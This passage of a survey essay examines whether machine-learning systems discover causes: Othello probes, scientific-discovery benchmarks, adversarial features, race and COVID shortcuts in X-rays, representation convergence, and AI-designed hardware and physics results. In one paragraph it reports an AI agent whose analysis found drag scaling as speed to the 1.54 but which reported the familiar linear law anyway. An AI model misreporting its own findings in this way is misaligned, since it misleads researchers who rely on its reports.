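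The board can be read from these numbers, but this is only a correlation, because the network might not use that information. To test this, Li's team intervened on the network, altering the activations to represent a board on which one disc had changed colour. The network's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when that board could never arise in a real game. The network therefore had an internal model of the board, in the sense that altering the model changed the network's answers.

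Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the discs were much easier to read from the network when labelled "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". The network had organised the game differently from the way people usually write it down, so researchers who searched only for the usual categories would have underestimated it.

Vafa and colleagues tested Othello networks of their own and were less impressed. For games with a finite number of states, their probe uses two measures:

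R = P(same prediction | same state)

D = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

A simpler game shows how R and D work. A counter starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can move left, move right or stay put. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. If a new task labels each position 0 or 1 at random, a network that keeps track of position should give both sequences the same label, which raises R. It should also be able to give a different label to sequences that end elsewhere, which raises D. The team rescaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

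Their Othello transformer chose legal moves 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.70 for R and 0.62 for D. It tended to confuse different boards on which the same moves were legal. Another type of network, which the team trained to reconstruct the whole board, often misplaced discs but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. The networks seemed to keep just enough information about the board to determine which moves were legal.

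That is compatible with what Li's team found, because a network can use an internal board for one purpose without using it for everything. Li's team tested whether altering the board changed the network's predictions of legal moves, the task it had learned. Vafa's team tested whether the network also relied on the board for unrelated tasks. Grouping boards by their legal moves resembles causal feature learning, which merges states that have the same effects. This grouping suits the task of predicting the next legal move, but it discards distinctions that matter for other tasks.

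Another problem is that the probe's scores do not always match how well networks learn new tasks, although Vafa and colleagues write that networks with better scores learn them better. A transformer without any Othello training scored as high as the trained one for R (0.71) and higher for D (0.84), but was only 75% accurate at working out who has more discs, against 96% for the trained one. The team reports the correlations between probe scores and success on new tasks without their signs. For a task about discs on the edge of the board, recalculating the correlation from the published figures gives −0.96, so better scores went with worse learning, though one untrained network with extreme scores accounts for much of this. The Othello scores are therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a world model. The evidence from the orbit experiment is stronger, because the poor force predictions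 do not depend on these scores.

### Learning from one's own experiments

A system trained only by observation can learn how to find causes, even though observation alone rarely determines what an intervention would do. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed this in 2023 by training agents to imitate an expert that first changed variables to see what affected what, then used the results to reach a goal. The agents took no actions of their own during training. When tested on systems with unfamiliar causal structures, they ran experiments and used what they found.

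The causal hierarchy theorem allows this, because the agents' training data recorded somebody else's interventions and the agents made their own interventions in the test. They had passively learned a strategy. The text used to train language models also contains many reports of experiments, so these models could have learned something similar even though their training was passive.

Newer tests let language models experiment directly. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) sets 324 tasks in which a model has to discover a law by experimenting on a simulated physical system. The laws are altered versions of real ones, so recalling the textbook versions does not help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests whether agents can choose experiments that identify the mechanism of a chemical reaction, and also grades the steps of their reasoning. The set of possible mechanisms is fixed, so an agent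 has to identify the right one but never has to propose one outside that set.

The task in *Unsatz* (2026) is more open. An agent receives a hidden system of interacting populations and a budget for experiments. It can choose the starting populations, hold one of them fixed or give the system a sudden push. It then writes a model, which may include variables that nobody can measure. The score depends only on the model's predictions, including some about interventions the agent could not perform. In Woodward's terms, an agent that did well would know more than the effects of its own actions.

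An agent can run experiments and still not believe the results. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) describes an agent studying how drag slows a moving object. Its analysis suggested that drag grew roughly as speed to the power 1.54, so that doubling the speed would almost triple the drag. The agent nevertheless reported the familiar law in which doubling the speed doubles the drag, on the grounds that it was simpler. That law still predicted the test data with an error of about 2%. In another trial, on gravity, an agent identified the mechanism but its predictions failed. The researchers had attempted only 23 of 60 planned trials, so these two examples are weak evidence of how often either outcome occurs.

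### Formulas and mechanisms

Two mechanisms can fit the same formula. A pump might clear a pond by driving the water through a filter or by creating a current that carries the mud to an outlet. Both could produce the same curve relating pump speed to water clarity, but removing the filter would stop the clearing only in the first case. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that this is the normal situation when models learn from data with very many variables. Many incompatible mechanisms fit the observations about equally well, so neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation shows that a model has found the right one.

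MechBench, which Zihan Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University published in September 2026, scores formulas and mechanisms separately. A formula relates the quantities an agent can observe. A mechanism also describes the hidden parts that produce them, and implies values for internal quantities that the formula leaves open. According to AI科技评论, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working through the company's Codex software, recovered 35.00% of the formulas in the core set of problems and 13.75% of the mechanisms. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which may do better. The size of the gap also depends on how strictly each answer is marked, but its direction is what one would expect from McCormick's argument.

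*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent's explanation of a dataset leads to correct predictions. The researchers took 244 published papers and turned the mechanism in each into a small program. They ran these programs on conditions taken from real but unrelated datasets, and replaced the scientific names so that agents could not rely on memory. An agent analyses the resulting data and explains in its own words how they arise. A separate language model, which sees only this explanation, then predicts whether the outcome would rise, fall or stay the same if one condition changed. The score is the share of these predictions that match the hidden mechanism.

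| Explanation | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism in words only | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 49.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| Mismatched mechanism | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No explanation | 16.7% | 16.8% |

In the hard tasks, overall trends in the data point the wrong way for at least six of the ten comparisons, much as the raw recovery rates did in the treatment example. GPT-5.6 Sol still got about half of the comparisons right. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse on these tasks than an explanation from a different problem, partly because missing or invalid answers counted as no explanation. Depending on the language model and setting, 11 to 86 of the 300 answers were missing or invalid.

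The agents had difficulty partly because they had to find the relevant evidence. When Xie and colleagues gave them a summary of how outcomes varied with conditions, scores on a sample of 40 tasks rose by 10 percentage points. Putting a mechanism into words also loses information. In the table, even a correct description scored 9 to 15 points lower without its equations, so an agent could have found more than its explanation conveys.

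*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested fourteen models and found that the model with the best fit to the data did not always have the correct law, and that a model with the correct law did not always fit the data best. On measurements of how gold absorbs neutrons, Qwen3.7-Max produced the best fit of any model, but its law included a peak that was not in the data. On how glass bends light of different colours, GPT-5.5 recovered the whole hidden law but fitted the data worse than the reference solution. On how a solution absorbs light, all fourteen models recovered the published form of the law, but none recovered the full hidden law, which went beyond the published form in a way the models could not have read about. This last result comes from only one task.

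*EurekaBench* (2026) scores agents on whether they respect known scientific constraints, how accurately they predict, and whether the mechanisms they propose yield insights that could guide further research. The strongest agents came close to human scientists in accuracy but scored much lower on insight.

### Tests for causes that nobody knows

An insight score is a sensible measure for a research assistant but a poor one for causal relations that people do not grasp, because a judge who cannot follow a mechanism has no reason to give it credit. A machine that had found a relation beyond human grasp would necessarily fail a test of explaining it to us, so failure would not show whether the machine had found such a relation or found nothing.

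A related limit of all the tests with a known answer is that the experimenters chose the answer, whether by writing the hidden law, choosing the reference mechanism or deciding that a network ought to represent the board. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can only check for a world model specified in advance. A network that divided up orbits in some other useful way would score badly. The five different force laws do not rule this out, because the search could build formulas only from the two masses and the distance. A single law in unfamiliar variables might have looked like a different formula in each sample. The poor force predictions do show that the network could not readily use whatever it had learned to work out forces.

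Altering a network's internals has the same weakness in a milder form. Li's team knew how changing a disc should affect the legal moves. With an unknown variable, researchers could still change part of the network and see that its predictions changed, but they would learn only about the network, not whether the variable corresponded to anything in the world.

Tests with altered or invented laws are more informative, because models cannot have read about the relations they have to find. A model that did well on them would rebut the charge that it only repeats causal claims from its training text, since it could find at least some causes without being told. It is harder to tell whether such a model could find causes in real data that people have missed, because the test designers can write only mechanisms they understand.

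A prediction about an intervention can be tested even when nobody knows the right answer in advance. Suppose the program at the pond predicts that running the pump for exactly 40 minutes at dawn will keep the water clear for a week, and nobody can see why. The keeper can try this on days chosen by coin toss and compare the results with those from the other days. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) holds that discovery means finding reusable mechanisms, and by that standard one successful intervention would not be enough. The keeper would have to test the program on other ponds, in other seasons and with kinds of change that were new to it. If its predictions kept coming true, it would be tracking a causal relation, whether or not anyone could explain it.

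## Experiments on patterns that models use and people cannot see

The pond keeper could test a program's advice without knowing what pattern it relied on. Researchers have also tried to isolate such patterns. Networks that classify images suit this work well because researchers can change an image pixel by pixel, then check whether people notice and whether the network's answer changes.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

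An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network give a wrong answer. In one well-known case, changes too faint for people to notice made a network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such changes exploit genuine patterns that people cannot see, whereas many researchers had attributed the mistakes to random quirks of the training data.

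They define a feature as a function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks, scaled so that its average is 0. Let the label *y* be +1 for dogs and −1 for birds. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

Here E means the average over all images. A feature is robust if it stays useful after an opponent has made the most harmful change δ to each image that a set limit allows:

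E[min_δ *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0

Suppose furriness has an average agreement of 0.8, and the permitted changes can lower this by at most 0.2. Furriness is robust because at least 0.6 remains. A faint texture might have an agreement of 0.5, which makes it useful, but the same changes might lower this by 2, to −1.5. The texture would then point to the wrong class, so it is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features.

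To find out whether real photographs contain such features, the team trained a network in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then chose a new class at random for each training photograph and altered its pixels slightly until the network assigned it to that class. They labelled the altered photograph with the new class, so a person might see an obvious dog labelled "ship". They trained a second network on the altered photographs alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They repeated the procedure with larger photographs from Restricted ImageNet.

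| Training photographs | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels fixed by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the second network had learned a good deal from labels that look random to people. In the harder version shown in the last row, every dog might be labeled "cat" and every cat "ship". A network that relied on visible features would then call ordinary dogs cats and score close to zero. The second network was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have relied heavily on features that people cannot see.

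The team also did the reverse, building photographs that kept only the features used by a network trained to resist adversarial changes. A new network, trained on these photographs in the ordinary way, was much harder to fool. Vulnerability to adversarial examples therefore depends on the training data as well as on how networks learn.

Changes designed to fool one network often fool others too. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the altered photographs from the harder version. The designs that learned most from these photographs were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. One would expect this if different networks learn many of the same invisible features.

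### Objections to the experiment

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, reviews the dispute that followed. Eric Wallace objected that the new labels came from a network trained on correct labels, so the first network's knowledge could have leaked into the second. Ilyas's team accepted this but replied that only non-robust features could have carried the knowledge. Gabriel Goh found that visible features did leak a little in the version with random labels. Leakage is less likely to explain the result of the harder version, where visible features point to the wrong class.

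The experiment does not explain every adversarial example. Some exploit a blind spot in a particular network rather than a feature of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs". Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged such cases.

Non-robust features may also be more familiar to people than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. Buckner cites an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at adversarial images and guessed, at rates well above chance, which labels a machine would give them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these features are as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, and concludes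 that they fail this stricter test.

Even if the features are real, they do not cause what the photograph shows. When a dog is photographed, it produces both the visible shape and the faint texture in the image. Editing the texture therefore changes the network's answer without changing which animal was photographed.

### Recorded race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to do it. They defined race as a social and legal category and used patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays from hospital systems that supplied no training images, the networks achieved AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.98 for Asian, Black and White patients.

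The team looked for ordinary explanations, such as differences in weight. But body mass index alone gave an AUROC of only 0.55, and recorded diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Dense bone appears bright on an X-ray, and average bone density differs between groups, so the team also capped the brightness of the images. The networks still reached an AUROC of about 0.95 for Black patients. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment also did well.

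They then degraded the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad areas of light and dark and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on high-pass images still did well when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray. Networks trained on low-pass images did much worse only when the blurring was severe. Even at a resolution of 4 × 4, which leaves 16 pixels, the networks did slightly better than chance.

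*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, gives more detail on where the information about race lies. The researchers divided each chest X-ray into nine squares. Blanking out any one square left the AUROC at 0.90 or 0.91. Training on a single square gave AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.88, with the best results from the top row. The researchers also took a network trained only to detect disease, froze its weights and trained a simple classifier on its internal activations. This classifier identified race with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.86, so the network had encoded information about race without being trained to do so.

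The causal question is what produces the pattern in the X-rays. When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on data with the same distribution of diseases in each group, the AUROC was only 0.75. This result deserves more attention than they give it, because disease may contribute more to the pattern than the other tests suggest. The network may also have done worse because balancing the groups left fewer images to learn from.

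Later work gives some support to an explanation based on a mixture of ordinary causes. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other hospitals. Their predictions of race were worse, did not carry over well between hospitals and seemed to depend on known confounders. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. If a few vital signs contain some information about race, an X-ray with tens of thousands of pixels could contain many weak clues that add up to a strong one. Gichoya's team accept that a combination of features could be part of the explanation.

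Ancestry, living conditions and medical care could all leave such clues. To separate their effects, researchers would need cases in which one changed while the others stayed the same. Filtering images or removing squares from them cannot provide such cases, because it changes nothing about the patient.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate model, made of rules that people could read, included the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

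Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where most recovered. The AAAS talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier.

Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, 20% would die without it, and 10% of other patients die. A network trained on the records would correctly predict 5% for asthma patients and 10% for the rest. If a hospital used these predictions to decide who could safely go home, it would send the asthma patients home first, and their death rate would rise to 20%. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers such a model correct for an insurer but in need of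 repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

Asthma led doctors to give more care, and the care prevented deaths, so there is a causal path from asthma to survival through the doctors' decisions, and this is not a case of confounding. A model that guided those decisions would break the path, and the more closely doctors followed the model, the sooner its predictions would fail.

Doctors recognised the problem because they could read the rule and knew how hospitals treated asthma. No experiment exposed it, and one that withheld intensive care would have been unethical. A test on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the prediction. The researchers judged the neural networks too risky for real patients because the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could find, so they chose logistic regression, a simpler method. Caruana later studied pneumonia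 risk with models that people can inspect and found that a history of chest pain or heart disease also seemed to lower the risk. He also warns that sudden jumps in risk at round numbers, such as a particular age, almost always come from human habits or policies.

### COVID detectors that recognised the source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out what they relied on. Their first dataset, like those of the earlier teams, combined images from separate sources. The 408 images of COVID patients came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 images without COVID came from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources would predict the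 disease perfectly. Joseph Janizek told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that a system can then "learn to recognize datasets" instead of disease.

The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop, but simpler networks had the same problem. So did the original networks when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID in it.

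The change of hospital showed that something was wrong but not what. Heat maps suggested that the networks relied partly on the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right, whose style differed between sources. To test this, the team swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image and left everything else unchanged. The network's estimated odds of COVID rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had as large an effect. In another test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

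People can see the letters but had not thought of them as evidence. Other differences between sources are harder to notice. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that were each built to detect one kind of shortcut. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

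A network can also do well at a new hospital for the wrong reason. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex from X-rays taken at hospitals that were not in their training data. If more men than women had COVID at both the old and new hospitals, a network that used sex to predict COVID would do well at both. The same caution applies to the race experiments, because success at other hospitals rules out patterns specific to one hospital but not confounders that the hospitals share.

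Some of what the COVID networks learned may have been medically sound. DeGrave's team trained another program to make negative images look positive, and it clouded the lungs in the images as well as adding letters. But the team concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

### Artefacts that become evidence

Researchers usually describe invisible patterns as either real features of the data or noise. Buckner proposes that some are artefacts, which he defines as systematic patterns created by an interaction between our instruments and the world. For example, the Doppler effect makes the horn of a passing train seem to drop in pitch, although the horn itself does not change. A listener who doesn't know about the effect might draw the wrong conclusion about the horn, but someone who understands it can use it to calculate the train's speed.

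Buckner's closest parallel to machine learning is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. For a signal that switches abruptly between −1 and 1, the sum is

(4/π)(sin *x* + sin 3*x*/3 + sin 5*x*/5 + …)

The sum should level off at 1 after each jump, but it first overshoots to about 1.18. With 125 waves instead of five, the overshoot is narrower but almost as high. The overshoot reliably shows that the signal has just jumped, but it is misleading about the signal's value. A doctor might use the overshoot in an electrical recording of a heart to time the beats, but an engineer who used it to set the voltage of a pacemaker could make a serious mistake. Whether an artefact is useful therefore depends on the purpose and on knowing how it arises.

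Non-robust features might be artefacts of this sort, produced by the way networks process images, or real patterns that human senses miss. Some birds have four types of colour receptor where most people have three, and can see differences in plumage that we cannot. Buckner recalls the philosopher W. V. Quine's suggestion that we find certain features natural because tracking them helped our ancestors to survive. Quine expected mature sciences to abandon many of these features, so we should not reject a feature just because it seems strange to us.

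To tell artefacts from real patterns, Buckner recommends classifying non-robust features and finding out which network designs produce which kind. Researchers have already done something similar with a faint chequerboard pattern in computer-generated images. They traced the pattern to one step in how the networks build an image, and largely removed it by replacing that step. Buckner also recommends triangulation, which means looking for the same pattern with many different methods. The five designs that Ilyas and colleagues compared are a start, but all five were neural networks that learned from the same photographs, so they could share artefacts as well as real patterns.

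Buckner's proposal distinguishes whether a pattern is an artefact from whether it carries causal information. The change in a train horn's pitch is an artefact by his definition, yet it depends causally on the train's speed. The asthma pattern also carried causal information. Using it to decide who needed care was dangerous, but once doctors had explained it, it became evidence that early and intensive treatment works.

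### Whether capable systems arrive at the same features

If different networks learn the same invisible features, perhaps all capable systems will end up with similar ones. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues for a similar idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different minds will tend to use the same high-level summaries of the world because the world makes some summaries much more useful than others.

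*Natural Latents* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for part of this idea. A natural latent is a variable that accounts for everything several observations have in common and that can be worked out even if some of them are missing. For example, the bias of a bent coin is roughly a natural latent for two long series of tosses. Either series is enough to estimate the bias, and once the bias is known, the first series does not help predict the second. Two agents that both use natural latents can in principle translate each other's terms, though they still have to find out which words match. The paper gives intuitive reasons to expect that many systems will use natural latents where they exist, but does not prove it.

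If the hypothesis is right, people are more likely to be able to grasp a machine's most useful variables. But the X-ray experiments show that a pattern can be present throughout the data without being part of any human concept. Most of the nine squares contained information about race, so anyone able to detect it could have found it in many parts of the image. Radiologists never noticed it, perhaps because they had no reason to look.

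Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it, increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in design, training data and type of input. The main evidence is a measure called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap:

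overlap = average over inputs *x* of |N_A(*x*) ∩ N_B(*x*)| / *k*

N_A(*x*) is the set of *k* inputs that model A represents as most similar to *x*, and N_B(*x*) is the corresponding set for model B. For example, if *k* is 10 and a vision model and a language model agree on three of the ten nearest neighbours of a typical photograph in a set of 1,000 captioned photographs, the overlap is 0.3, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

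This measure does not account for distance. One model might place a beagle close to a terrier, fairly close to a cat and far from a bus. Another might place the cat almost as far away as the bus. With *k* = 2, the beagle's nearest neighbours in both models would be the terrier and the cat, so the overlap would be perfect.

Raw similarity scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the world. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that larger models and comparisons across many layers can inflate the scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly mismatched inputs. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), agreement about neighbours still increased with model size after the correction, but the increase largely disappeared on several measures of geometry. Gröger's team therefore argue for an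 "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which things are similar but not on how similar they are.

*From Plato to Aristotle* also describes a 2026 test by Koepke and colleagues. The overlap between vision and language models fell sharply when they used a larger set of images and captions with *k* fixed, but stayed stable when *k* grew in proportion to the set. This is probably because the models agree about broad groups more than about finer distinctions. Among 1,000 photographs, the ten nearest to a beagle may include most of the dogs, so both models can produce similar lists. Among a million, the ten nearest may all be beagles in similar poses, and the two lists may differ.

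*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. It adds that researchers disagree about what the shared representation is supposed to represent. The evidence so far supports partial convergence among models, mostly on coarse similarities.

Different networks can agree on features that people do not see, as shown by adversarial examples that fool one network after another. There is also some overlap with biological vision. Buckner cites studies in which image networks and the visual cortex of monkeys seemed to pick out the same kinds of features at comparable stages of processing.

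Agreement between models is also weak evidence that a feature is causal, because these similarity measures involve no intervention and models often learn from similar data. Ten networks trained on DeGrave's first dataset could all have represented the style of the letters on the X-rays, even though the letters had nothing to do with COVID.

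## Cases in science and engineering where a machine result came before its explanation

A physical test can sometimes show that networks have found a cause, which agreement between networks cannot do. Engineers can build a device that a program has designed, and doctors can give patients a drug that a program has picked out. In the Physics World feature *AI's black box problem*, Malone (2026) asks what happens if AI produces answers that we can't, or don't, understand. News reports have presented several recent results as such answers, but the results usually look less mysterious in the research papers.

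The results differ in what they leave unexplained. Sometimes a program uses well-known laws to produce a design too intricate for anyone to summarise. In other cases it finds a new relation that people can state in familiar terms, such as charge and mass. An experiment may also confirm an effect whose mechanism nobody knows, as has often happened in medicine without machines.

### Radio chips with unfamiliar layouts

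Wireless devices contain chips with small metal structures that guide, filter and combine radio signals. To design such a structure for very short radio waves, an engineer usually starts from a standard template and adjusts its dimensions. Karahan, Liu and colleagues, in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, write that this can require years of expertise. In 2024 their group at Princeton published an alternative called inverse design, in which the engineer specifies what the structure should do to a signal and a program searches for a shape that does it.

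In *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta, from the same group, design antennas by dividing a surface into small cells, which allows almost any shape. If each cell can be metal or bare, a surface of 10 by 10 cells has 2^100 possible layouts to search, or about a million trillion trillion. Calculating a layout's response from the laws of electromagnetism is slow, so the group estimates it with neural networks. In the 2024 paper, Karahan and colleagues report that their method produces designs in minutes, and they demonstrate it on several metal structures and on complete circuits.

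ZME Science described the method as a "black box" that could lead to unforeseen failures in medical devices or vehicles. According to Electronics For You's *AI driven design of advanced wireless chips*, Kaushik Sengupta, one of the researchers, said the program sometimes produces flawed designs as well as efficient ones, so people still have to check its work.

But the chips obey laws that physicists have known since the nineteenth century, so engineers can work out the effect of any intervention on the layout. For example, they can remove one patch of metal in a simulation and calculate how the signal changes. They may still lack a short explanation of why the whole layout works. An engineer can say which part of a conventional filter blocks which frequencies, but in a machine-made layout the effect of one patch may depend on dozens of others, and there may be no short explanation.

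### Gravitational-wave detectors that exist only in simulation

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as collisions between black holes. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected them, sends laser light down two perpendicular arms, each 4 km long. A passing wave slightly lengthens one arm and shortens the other, which changes the light when the two beams meet again.

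In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in Physical Review X in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari looked for better arrangements of lasers and mirrors. Ten optical elements allow more than 100 million arrangements, and each element also has its own settings, such as how much light a mirror reflects. No one could test all of these one by one, so the researchers described the arrangements with numbers that a program could adjust. They used a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets all the light through is effectively absent, so the program can move gradually from one arrangement to another by changing how much light each mirror lets through. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers.

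Their program, Urania, starts from thousands of designs, adjusts them to improve their sensitivity and removes parts that make no difference. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had found some 50 designs that beat Voyager, a proposed successor to the current LIGO detectors. The researchers had already tuned Voyager's settings for each task, so the new designs' advantage came from a different arrangement. The best design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager, so it could detect the same collision about 4.1 times as far away and cover about 69 (4.1³) times the volume of space.

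These figures come from simulations, which include quantum noise and laser noise. A thorough search can exploit weaknesses in a simulation. When the researchers calculated sensitivity at too few frequencies, the program often produced what they call "pathological" solutions, presumably designs that did well only at those frequencies. A real detector might reveal other weaknesses in the simulations.

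Krenn and colleagues went on to work out how several of the best designs function. Most of the designs they examined have an unusual L-shaped layout in which a separate laser feeds each arm. Light leaves the corner of the L through two outputs. If the lasers are exactly out of step, the ordinary laser light has opposite signs in the two outputs, while the signal from a gravitational wave has the same sign in both. In simplified form, with S for the signal and C for the laser light, the outputs are S + C and S − C. A mirror across one output sends its light back to join the other, and the laser light cancels:

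(S + C) + (S − C) = 2S

This explanation uses only familiar physics and appeared in the same paper as the designs. The researchers studied only some of the designs this closely, so people may not understand the rest yet, but there is no obvious reason the same kind of analysis would fail on them.

### One-sided forces in a dusty plasma

The chip and detector programs could rely on simulations because physicists know the laws involved. They know much less about the forces in a dusty plasma. A plasma is a gas in which some atoms have split into electrons and positive ions, and a dusty plasma also contains small solid particles. Saturn's rings are one example.

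Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, describe experiments at Emory University with 9 to 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across. The spheres floated above a metal electrode while the team recorded their paths in three dimensions. In the team's model, the horizontal acceleration of particle *i* is

a_i = Σ_j f_ij + e_i − γ_i v_i

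Here f_ij is the push or pull of particle *j* on particle *i*, e_i is the force from the surroundings and γ_i v_i is the drag of the gas on particle *i*, where v_i is its velocity. Each is divided by the mass of particle *i*. A separate neural network learned each of the three parts. On stretches of the recording not used in training, the model accounted for more than 99% of the variation in acceleration.

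Yu and colleagues point out that this score tests only the sum of the three parts, and the sum could be right even if the parts were wrong. They therefore calculated the particles' masses in two ways. One used the drag, which depends on a particle's diameter, and the known density of the plastic. The other used the forces between particles. Two particles at the same height push each other equally hard, so if one accelerates 2.6 times as much as the other, the other must have 2.6 times its mass. The two methods gave consistent results.

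When two particles floated at different heights, the forces between them were no longer equal and opposite. In one pair, the lower particle pushed the upper one about twice as hard as the upper one pushed back. When the difference in height was larger, the upper particle attracted the lower one instead of repelling it. This happens because ions stream down past each particle and gather beneath it, and this positively charged wake attracts the negatively charged particle below. The stream of ions carries the missing momentum, so Newton's third law still holds for the system as a whole.

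Plasma physicists already knew about these wakes. *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters* (2026) attributes the repeated melting of clusters of charged particles to one-sided forces, and it cites work from the 1990s on attraction between charged particles in flowing plasmas.

In the simplest theory, a particle's charge is proportional to the cube root of its mass, so a particle with twice the mass has 26% more charge. Yu and colleagues found that the charge was proportional to the mass raised to a power between 0.30 and 0.80, and that the power was larger at higher gas pressure. At a power of 0.80, a particle with twice the mass has 74% more charge.

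Theory also says that only the plasma affects the screening length λ, which measures how far the force between two particles reaches. The standard formula for the force at distance ρ is

F = (A/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ) e^(−ρ/λ)

where A depends on the two charges. For two small particles, the team's fit gave a λ of 0.42 mm. For one of those particles and a heavier one it gave 0.48 mm. If the distance doubles from 0.5 mm to 1 mm, the formula makes the force fall by a factor of 8.5 between the small particles but by a factor of 7.5 between the unequal ones.

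These relations are new, but people can state them in terms of charge, mass and distance, partly because the researchers chose those variables. The researchers also built Newton's second law into the model and assumed that forces act between pairs of particles. The claims about what pushes what depend heavily on these assumptions, as well as on the recorded motion. Yu and colleagues suggest that some natural laws "may be more complex than our intuition can handle", but the relations they report are fairly simple. The exact law is still unknown, because the forces depart systematically from the standard formula.

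### Two antibiotics

People found the antibiotic enterololin, and a machine helped to explain how it works. In *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic*, Catacutan, Tran and colleagues (2025) describe screening 10,747 molecules for activity against a type of *E. coli* that colonises the gut in some people with inflammatory bowel disease. Enterololin stopped the bacteria and, combined with a second compound, suppressed the infection in mice while largely preserving their other gut bacteria.

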